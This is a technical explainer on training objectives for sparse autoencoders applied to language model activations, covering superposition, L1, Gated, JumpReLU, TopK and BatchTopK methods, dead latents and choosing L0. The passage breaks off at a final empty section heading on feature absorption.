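# Training objectives for sparse autoencoders on language model activations beyond reconstruction loss

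## What a sparse autoencoder is, and why low reconstruction error is not enough

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Researchers look at the texts on which each direction appears and try to work out what it represents. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour. The training objective mostly measures how accurately the autoencoder copies its input, but very different lists of directions can copy the same input equally well.

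### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, the activation vector, for each token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small open model whose activation vectors have 512 entries.

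The simplest way to read such a vector would be one entry at a time. Entries are called neurons where the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

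The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the model represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature here is a property, such as being in Arabic script, that the model is assumed to represent as a direction. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions and varying how often each feature was present. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners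 of a pentagon.

Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully on also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. It does little harm when features are rare, because two are rarely on together and a nonlinear function can filter out small false readings.

Superposition has not been established in large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis, and mixed neurons have at least one other cause. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and single neurons still responded to several things. An example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, shows why. If the neuron fires for one feature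 only, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. Barez and colleagues add that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, which makes their success weak evidence for superposition.

### The encoder, the decoder and the objective

An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and learns to reconstruct it. A sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer wider than its input, but only a few of the layer's units may be active at once. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition that a dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence contains very few.

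Let x be an activation vector with d entries. The encoder turns it into a code z with m entries, where m is usually several times d:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction x̂ of the activation vector:

x̂ = Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

W is a matrix with m rows, and each row gives a large value when the input x points along it. The encoder subtracts the offset vector b and the decoder adds it back, while c holds one offset per row of W. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. D is a matrix with m columns, d₁ to dₘ, which usually have length one. A latent is one unit of the middle layer, together with its encoder direction (row i of W), used to compute its value from the input, and its decoder direction (column i of D), which is multiplied by that value and added to the reconstruction. The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions. The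 code is the list of latent values for one input, most of them zero.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + …

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its copy. Each R is an added term weighted by its λ. The original and simplest version adds only the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code. Instead of using this penalty, TopK autoencoders keep the k largest latent values for each token and set the rest to zero. Other terms depend on the dictionary, on the code for a second version of the text, on another training run, or on what the language model computes next.

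Some pressure towards sparsity is necessary, because an autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions can simply copy its input x. For each entry of x, one latent can hold the positive part and another the negative part. The reconstruction error is then zero, but the latents are just the original neurons split by sign.

### A short history

The mathematics came from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) learned a sparse code for natural images and used it to account for how cells in the visual cortex respond. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined the overcomplete case, in which the code has more elements than the input has dimensions. Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the layers of a language model in 2021.

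This line of work began in autumn 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published within weeks of each other. Cunningham and colleagues found their latents easier to describe than neurons or principal components, though the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Bricken and colleagues tried classical dictionary-learning algorithms, which search for the best code for each input separately. They chose the cruder autoencoder because it scales to billions of activation vectors and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

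By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Enthusiasm declined in 2025, after simple baselines did better at detecting and steering concepts that researchers had named in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that the method's strength is finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline.

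### What the usual numbers measure

Papers report two numbers almost without exception. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. For TopK autoencoders Barez and colleagues give a common range of 32 to 150, out of dictionaries that may hold thousands or millions of latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

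Here x̄ is the mean activation vector, and both sums run over the same tokens. An autoencoder that always returned the mean would score 0, and one that reproduced every activation exactly would score 1. The raw error is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations, so *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image model, reports an explained variance of 0.9978 as its main measure of reconstruction. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the complement, which is the error divided by the error of always predicting the mean.

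A third metric is the fraction of latents that are dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. Latents can die because they start out pointing at empty regions of activation space, because a heavy sparsity penalty suppresses them early, or because other latents learn the common patterns first and leave them nothing useful to represent. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With these two measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

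None of these numbers measures whether the latents are meaningful. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure that does, but found none satisfactory. One candidate, the total information in the autoencoder and its codes, could be better for runs with hundreds of active latents per token than for sparser runs.

### Two dictionaries for the same four points

To see the difficulty, suppose a language model had activation vectors with only two entries and represented two features, food along the first axis and money along the second. The activation vector is (1, 0) for a recipe, (0, 1) for a bank statement, (2, 1) for a restaurant review that mentions prices, and (1, 2) for a grocer's accounts. We set b to zero.

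The first dictionary has three latents, which point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1). It reconstructs the recipe, the statement and the review with one latent each. The accounts need two latents, since (1, 2) is half of (2, 1) plus one and a half times (0, 1). The second dictionary replaces (2, 1) with (1, 2), so the accounts need one latent and the review needs two. Both dictionaries reconstruct all four points exactly, and both have an L0 of 1.25. The L1 penalty is also the same for both, because they are mirror images, and a one-layer encoder of the kind above can compute either set of codes. Yet someone who interprets the first dictionary will report that the model has a concept of restaurant reviews, and someone who interprets the second will report a concept of grocers' accounts.

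| Dictionary | Latents | Error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, money | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Food, money, restaurant review | 3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Food, money, grocer's accounts | 3 | 0 | 1.25 |
| One latent per text | 4 | 0 | 1 |

In the table, L0 is worst for the dictionary that matches the model's two features and best for the one that only lists the texts. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure.

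Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation can have more than one sparse code. With the first dictionary, (1, 2) is also one unit of food plus two of money, which again takes two latents. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove more generally in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates a classical condition that rules this out. The code is unique if the smallest set of dictionary directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others has more than twice as many members as the code has active latents. In a plane, any three directions form such a set, so a code with two active latents doesn't meet the condition.

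### Four aims that the error leaves out

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and warns against treating one kind of success as evidence of another. A latent can have a clear description without playing the part in the model's computation that the description suggests. It can also be useful for a task without having a clear description or playing such a part. People who use sparse autoencoders mostly want latents that each represent one concept, reappear in another training run, stay the same when the wording or data shifts, and play a part in the model's computation.

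Low reconstruction error does not ensure that each latent represents one concept. In feature splitting, one broad concept is spread over several narrower latents. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that activates only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, and two more that activate on apostrophes in particular contractions. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific latent does so in its place. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for "short" activates instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature implies another, reconstruction can stay perfect at every degree of absorption, while the sparsity penalty falls as absorption increases.

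A finding about a latent is also more useful if a second training run finds the same latent, but Barez and colleagues report that fewer than half of latents may reappear when the random seed changes. According to Nelson and colleagues, for runs to agree, the error has to be low, the data has to be dense, directions that appear together have to be distinct enough, and latents have to appear in varied enough combinations. The last requirement is an obstacle because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no reconstruction objective can, without some further assumption, reliably separate two features that always occur together. Agreement between runs is only a minimum requirement, because two runs can make the same mistake.

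Low reconstruction error also doesn't show that a latent responds to the same content when the wording changes. Peng and colleagues reproduce texts that activate a latent labelled "Byzantine Empire", and these include English, French and Spanish phrases for the Eastern Roman Empire, as a user would hope from the label. But reconstruction error is computed separately for each activation vector, so a dictionary with three latents, one per language, could score just as well. How consistently a latent should respond across wordings depends on what it is claimed to represent. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent for a grammatical contrast should still activate when the vocabulary changes, but a latent for a particular word need not.

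The last aim is for the latents to reflect what the language model itself does. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that because an autoencoder trains on activations alone, its latents could reflect patterns in the text that have no bearing on the model's behavior. To check, they set a latent for Arabic script to zero, and the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. Reconstruction error also counts every direction of variance equally, whether or not later layers depend on it. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more forgiving measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase caused by setting the activations to zero.

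Each aim has its own kind of added term or constraint, and most of them need something beyond the activation vector and its copy.

| Aim | Kind of term or constraint | What it needs besides the activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| One concept per latent | A penalty or limit on active latents; a penalty on decoder directions that overlap | Nothing |
| The same latents in another run | A term that rewards agreement between runs with different seeds | A second autoencoder, in training at the same time |
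| The same latents when wording or data shift | A penalty on differences between the codes of two views, such as a sentence and its paraphrase | A second view of the same content |
| Latents that the model uses | A penalty on changes in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector | The rest of the language model |

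## Choosing a sparsity penalty or constraint

Most users want to limit L0, the number of active latents per token. Gradient descent cannot lower it directly, because a small change in a latent's value almost never changes whether the latent is active. Each available method works around this differently and has its own drawback.

### The L1 penalty

The L1 penalty replaces the count of active latents with the sum of their values, giving λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ). Its slope is λ for every active latent, regardless of the latent's value. The penalty therefore switches off latents that contribute little, but it also shrinks the values of latents that should stay active.

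A one-dimensional case shows by how much. Suppose a feature has strength x, and a single latent with a decoder direction of length one represents it with the value f. Training minimises

(x − f)² + λf

The derivative of the loss (x − f)² + λf with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at f = x − λ/2. With x = 1 and λ = 0.4, the latent takes the value 0.8, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36. The correct value of 1 would give a higher loss of 0.40. Researchers call this shrinkage. The penalty subtracts the same λ/2 from strong and weak features, so a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears, as *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* also points out.

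Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then adjusted only the latents' values to reduce the error. The values rose on average in autoencoders trained with L1, as the derivation predicts, but showed no overall shift in TopK autoencoders. The adjustment closed only part of the gap in error between L1 and TopK autoencoders, so L1 also increases error in ways other than shrinking the values.

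A second weakness of the penalty is that it depends only on zᵢ, while the reconstruction depends on the product zᵢdᵢ. If training makes a decoder direction ten times longer and the matching encoder weights ten times smaller, the reconstruction and the set of active latents stay the same, but that latent's penalty falls to a tenth of its previous value. Without some constraint, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the code any sparser.

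There are two cures. One is to rescale every decoder column to length one after each training step. The other is to weight each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction:

λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + … + zₘ‖dₘ‖)

When the penalty on each activation zᵢ is weighted by the length of its decoder column dᵢ, lengthening dᵢ raises the penalty by exactly as much as shrinking zᵢ lowers it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes both this weighting and the alternative of fixing the columns at length one. TopK autoencoders need neither because they have no sparsity penalty, though Gao and colleagues found that columns of length one still reduced the reconstruction error slightly.

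L1 also makes L0 hard to control, because you can't tell in advance which λ will give a particular L0. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, raises λ linearly over the first third of training and then adjusts it automatically until L0 reaches a target.

### Gated autoencoders

The encoder has two jobs: deciding which latents are active, and estimating how strongly. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a Google DeepMind paper from 2024, therefore gave each job its own set of numbers. For latent i, a gate value gᵢ decides whether the latent is active, and a magnitude rᵢ supplies its value:

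zᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The two share an encoder direction and differ only in scale and offset, so the design adds just two numbers per latent. Its loss has three parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂(g)‖²

The yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, so the L1 penalty acts on the positive part of gᵢ. On its own, this penalty would push every gate shut. The third part of the loss prevents this by training the gate values to produce their own reconstruction of the activation vector, x̂(g). This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values cannot distort the dictionary. The penalty still shrinks the gate values but not the magnitudes.

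In the 2024 tests on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, L1 autoencoders produced reconstructions that were systematically too short, especially at larger λ. Gated autoencoders produced reconstructions of about the right length. They also needed roughly half as many active latents for comparable fidelity, even though the L1 autoencoders had 50% larger dictionaries to equalise compute. The gain in interpretability was much less clear. Raters scored 342 latents from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable) without knowing which method had produced each one. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06).

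### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

A JumpReLU autoencoder reaches a similar result with one encoder and a learned threshold θᵢ for each latent. Write πᵢ for the pre-activation, the number that the encoder computes for latent i before any nonlinear function. Then

zᵢ = πᵢ if πᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A threshold helps when a pre-activation is slightly positive on tokens that lack the feature. An ordinary ReLU keeps those small values. Lowering the encoder's bias can remove them, but it also lowers the values on tokens that have the feature. A threshold sets the small values to zero and leaves the large ones unchanged.

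With a threshold in place, the loss can contain L0 itself:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

In the one-dimensional case, leaving out a feature of strength x adds x² to the error, and keeping it adds a penalty of λ. It is therefore best to keep the feature at full value whenever x² > λ. With λ = 0.4, the threshold is √0.4, about 0.63, so a feature of strength 1 is kept at 1.

The difficulty is training θᵢ. Moving a threshold slightly changes nothing for a given token unless that token's pre-activation happens to lie between the old position and the new one, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly. A small rise in θᵢ switches the latent off for the few tokens just above the threshold, and each of those tokens saves λ but loses the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues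 show that the slope of the average loss is

(A − λ) × p

Here p is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. A is the average of 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂) over tokens whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and it measures how much the error would grow without the latent. If A is below λ, the threshold should rise.

Almost no token lies exactly at the threshold, so training estimates the threshold's gradient from tokens in a narrow window around it. The autoencoder computes its codes with the real jump, but the gradient calculation treats the jump as a steep ramp of width ε, which makes this a straight-through estimate. The estimate is noisy if ε is too small, because few tokens fall inside the window, and biased if ε is too large. *Jumping Ahead* uses 0.001, for activation vectors scaled to a mean squared length of one, while *SynthSAEBench* uses 1.0 for its synthetic data. A width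 copied from another recipe is therefore of little use without the matching scaling. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this loss and lists the width as an extra setting to choose.

In the original version of JumpReLU, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, and the reconstruction error alone trains all other parameters. In 2024 tests on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than Gated ones at the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK ones. Raters who judged 405 latents found the three methods about equally interpretable. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, adopted JumpReLU because of its slight advantage in reconstruction.

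Compared with Gated autoencoders, JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, and such latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, but that could still be close to 80 latents, which together would contribute at least 8 to L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that some of the advantage JumpReLU and TopK have over Gated autoencoders may come from these latents.

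Users who want a particular L0 can replace the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)², which is smallest when L0 equals the target. This works under ordinary conditions but can miss the target when training adds noise. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise to the pre-activations of autoencoders with a target of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another setting, L0 exceeded the target by 30%.

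### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK trains on reconstruction error alone, so there is no λ to tune and no penalty shrinking the latent activations. It fixes L0 at k. Latents outside a token's top k receive no gradient from that token.

TopK also removes many weak, spurious activations. Gao and colleagues described latents by the short token patterns that activate them. At a similar L0, these descriptions accounted for over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for L1 latents, with only slightly lower precision for TopK.

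Its main fault is that every token gets the same number of latents, though a full stop may need far fewer than the last word of a complex legal sentence. Another fault appears when k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector. The autoencoder can then do well by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them almost all the time. In GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues began to see these dense latents around k = 256 and found many at k = 512.

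BatchTopK limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values across all tokens. Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens, one with values 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.15 and the other with values 0.4 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two largest values from each token, including the 0.1. BatchTopK keeps 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.4, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK amounts to penalizing activity with a separate penalty strength for each token, while BatchTopK uses one strength for the whole batch.

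A drawback of BatchTopK is that a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch. After training, users therefore replace the batch rule with a single fixed threshold, which turns the autoencoder into a JumpReLU autoencoder with the same threshold for every latent. Barez and colleagues describe this as standard practice. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK at every k tried. Compared with JumpReLU, BatchTopK did less damage to the language model's predictions only at k = 16.

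### Saturating penalties

A saturating penalty is a compromise between L1, which grows in proportion to a latent's value, and L0, which adds the same amount for every active latent. It rises steeply near zero and then levels off. One version is the sum of tanh(s·zᵢ‖dᵢ‖), where s sets how quickly it levels off. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses this version with s = 4 in its JumpReLU autoencoders, following a recipe that Anthropic published in 2025. In that recipe, the sparsity gradient updates the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds.

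Another version is the p-norm penalty, λ Σᵢ zᵢ^p, with p between 0 and 1. Its slope with respect to zᵢ, λp·zᵢ^(p−1), is small when zᵢ is large but grows without limit as zᵢ approaches zero, so a latent whose value gets close to zero is hard to increase again.

The table compares the methods on a token with four orthogonal features of strengths 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.15. It gives the values that minimise each loss, with unit-length decoder directions and λ = 0.4, or k = 2 for TopK.

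| Method | Strength 2 | Strength 1 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gated | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| JumpReLU with L0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh, s = 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| p-norm, p = ½ | 1.93 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |

Values of λ are not comparable across rows, so the number of zeros is no reason to prefer one method over another. The important difference is how much each method distorts the values it keeps. The p-norm loss can also have two local minima, which the table doesn't show. For the feature of strength 0.5, one is at zero, with a loss of 0.250, and the other is at 0.32, with a loss of 0.259. Gradient descent can settle in either one, depending on where it starts. L1 doesn't have this problem when the dictionary is fixed, which is one reason it was the natural first choice.

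### Reviving dead latents

Any rule that sets values to zero can leave a latent stuck there, because an inactive latent usually receives no gradient. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues supplies one. For each token they compute the error that the active latents leave, e = x − x̂. They then take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, let these build their own reconstruction ê of the leftover error, and add

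α‖e − ê‖²

to the loss, with α usually 1/32. The dead latents learn to represent something that the dictionary lacks, until they are useful enough to enter the top k. The extra term adds about 10% to the computing cost. It occasionally produced invalid numbers in very large runs, and Gao and colleagues then set it to zero for that step.

The JumpReLU recipe that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso follow adds a small penalty for each dead latent, based on how far its pre-activation falls below the threshold. This pushes the latent to become active again, whether or not it has anything useful to represent. The original JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents without this term. Gated autoencoders with the original loss had the most dead latents in the same tests, around 40% at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, even though training periodically reset them. Weighting the L1 penalty by decoder length and letting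 the third part of the loss train the decoder together made the resets unnecessary.

### How many latents should be active

All of these methods still require choosing L0, directly or through λ. Papers have mostly treated the choice as neutral. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for each method and prefer the method with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, and that below it the method with lower reconstruction error can learn the worse dictionary.

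Their simplest example has two features at right angles, each of strength 1. Only the first is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the rest. The autoencoder can use only one latent per token. If the latent points along the first feature, the error is 0 when that feature is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.4 across all tokens. If it points along a 60:40 mixture of the two, the errors are about 0.31 and 0.08 and the average falls to 0.15, so training for low error will lead the latent to the mixture.

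They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic activation vectors built from known features. The first experiment used five features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was correlated with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five features. With L0 set to 1.8, it moved away from the correct dictionary even when training started there. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the correlated feature, positive when the correlation was positive and negative when it was negative. In a language model, a negative correlation between French poetry and Harry Potter would give the French poetry latent a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

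The second experiment used 50 features with a true L0 of 11.

| L0 in training | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Mixtures in every latent |
| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Many true features, and some mixtures |

At L0 = 5, the trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. This weakens the 2024 rankings of Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, which were based largely on such comparisons.

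Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for TopK with orthogonal features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some tokens have more than k active features. The number of active features presumably varies from token to token, so a k equal to the average would be too small for some tokens, which favors BatchTopK or JumpReLU over plain TopK. However, the proof assumes an autoencoder without offsets. It also predicts mixing between uncorrelated features that sometimes occur together, but in the five-feature experiment the mixing disappeared when the correlation was zero, so the pressure to mix features may be weaker in practice than the proof suggests.

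The true L0 of a language model is unknown, but the overlap between an autoencoder's decoder directions may help estimate it. These directions should overlap more when many latents have absorbed part of the same feature. In synthetic data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. The measure was then compared with sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept. This comparison used BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b with 500 million tokens for each. Across more than 100 probing tasks, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where the overlap began to rise sharply.

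"Sparse but Wrong" estimates that the best L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b is 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders it surveyed had an L0 below 100, and the common range of 32 to 150 would also be too low for that layer. The estimate does not carry over to other autoencoders, because the best L0 depends on dictionary size. In the paper's experiment on data with 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the autoencoder had only 25 latents.

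The evidence from language models is more limited than the evidence from synthetic data. It covers a few layers of two small models, and some of the overlap curves are so flat that they only rule out values that are clearly too low. Probing also favours latents that match concepts people have already labelled. Gao and colleagues found that the best L0 depended on the test. As L0 rose, their latents got better at detecting labelled concepts and had more specific effects on the model's output, until L0 approached the number of dimensions. But simple token patterns described the latents less well. Someone who wants latents with short descriptions may therefore prefer a lower L0 than someone who wants to detect concepts, though according to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, some of those latents will be mixtures.

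In these experiments, JumpReLU was less sensitive than BatchTopK to a poorly chosen sparsity setting. On synthetic data, a wide range of λ values gave an L0 close to the true L0. When L0 was too high on Gemma-2-2b, JumpReLU autoencoders did much better at probing than BatchTopK autoencoders. A likely reason is that BatchTopK's single threshold cannot suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, most BatchTopK latents appeared purer than at 200, but others showed signs of being active far too often.

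Starting with too high an L0 and lowering it is also safer than starting too low and raising it. In the 50-feature experiment, autoencoders that went from an L0 of 20 down to 11 learned the true features, but those that went from 2 up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

### Soft penalties on top of TopK

TopK was meant to make sparsity penalties unnecessary, but *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) found that the two can work together. The paper tested only vision models, so the combination is worth trying on language models, but these results don't show that it works there.

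Both of their penalties act on the values before the top k are selected. Write a for those values, after a ReLU, and z for the code that remains after selection. The first penalty is the L1 norm of what the selection discards:

λ‖a − z‖₁

In ordinary TopK training, a latent can have a moderately high value on tokens or images where it just misses selection. Penalising only the unselected values pushes them towards zero without shrinking the selected ones, as an ordinary L1 penalty would. When Jacquier and colleagues penalised the selected values as well, reconstruction deteriorated much faster as the penalty weight λ grew, and the best interpretability score was lower.

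The second penalty is the ratio of two norms:

λ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂

The ratio ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂ equals √n when n latents have equal nonzero values and the rest are zero, so its square works as an effective number of active latents. For the values 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.15, the ratio is 3.65/2.30, or about 1.59, which gives 2.5 effective latents. Doubling all the values leaves the ratio unchanged, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't lower the penalty. Gradient descent on the ratio raises any value above ‖a‖₂²/‖a‖₁ and lowers the other nonzero values. That threshold is 1.44 in the example, so only the 2 would grow. Jacquier and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained autoencoders, where the largest value rose and the others fell away faster.

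They trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents on image embeddings from three models, with two datasets, three values of k and three seeds. Their main score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, according to the vision model's own embeddings. These are the results for the Open Images dataset at k = 64:

| Vision model | Measure | TopK alone | With L1 on unselected latents | With L1/L2 ratio |
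|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity score | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| CLIP | Explained variance | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.767 |
| SigLIP2 | Similarity score | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| SigLIP2 | Explained variance | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.759 |
| Supervised ViT | Similarity score | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |
| Supervised ViT | Explained variance | 0.704 | 0.706 | 0.720 |

The L1 term on unselected latents gave the larger gain in similarity every time, and the gains were largest for the model with the lowest starting score. Jacquier and colleagues chose λ separately for each configuration to maximise the similarity score on validation data, which favours the penalised versions. A second measure, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class, was not used to choose λ and also improved in almost every case.

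A TopK autoencoder overfits to the k used in training, so its reconstruction error rises if a user later keeps more than k latents. Both penalties removed this effect, but only the ratio penalty also reduced the error when a user kept fewer latents than in training, because it had concentrated the reconstruction in the largest latent values.

Jacquier and colleagues apply both penalties only to latents that at least one image in the batch has selected. A latent that no image selects gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a penalty on it can only push it down. Without the restriction, the number of dead latents in one CLIP autoencoder rose from 40 to 2,514.

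### Picking a method and spotting a bad choice

TopK and BatchTopK are the easiest starting points for testing an added term in the objective. They fix L0 during training, so an accidental change in sparsity cannot explain a change in the results. With JumpReLU or L1, the added term can shift L0, so the comparison requires autoencoders matched for L0 after training. BatchTopK is usually better than TopK because it lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. TopK makes sense when every token must have the same number of active latents, or when a token's code must not depend on the rest of the batch during training.

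JumpReLU suits users who have the resources to tune it and want a separate threshold for each latent. Each training step takes little compute because it needs no sorting. Gated autoencoders need up to 50% more compute per step and their reconstructions were worse in 2024 evaluations, but they have the fewest latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. L1 remains a useful baseline because it is simple and its faults are well understood. None of these methods stops the training objective from rewarding feature absorption.

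Several checks need no labelled data and can reveal a bad choice early:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| With the decoder fixed, refitting the values of active latents raises most of them | Shrinkage from an L1 penalty |
| The L1 penalty keeps falling while L0 and the error stay the same | Decoder directions are growing longer |
| Overlap between decoder directions jumps as L0 goes down | L0 is too low |
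| Many latents are active on a large share of tokens | L0 is too high, or close to the number of dimensions |
| L0 settles far from its target | JumpReLU thresholds are not keeping up; check the window width and any added noise |
| The error rises when a user keeps more than k latents | The autoencoder has fitted itself to its training k |
| The share of dead latents grows after a new penalty goes in | The penalty acts on latents that get no gradient from the reconstruction |

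The table omits low reconstruction error because it can occur alongside several of these faults. One practical way to choose L0 is to train a few autoencoders, starting well above the expected L0 and lowering it until the overlap starts to increase.

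## Keeping one concept in one latent

L1, JumpReLU and TopK all encourage feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. The main remedies change the loss to discourage this. Matryoshka autoencoders add further reconstruction-error terms, OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions, and C²R penalises similar latents for dividing the tokens of a batch between them.

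### Why sparsity rewards absorption

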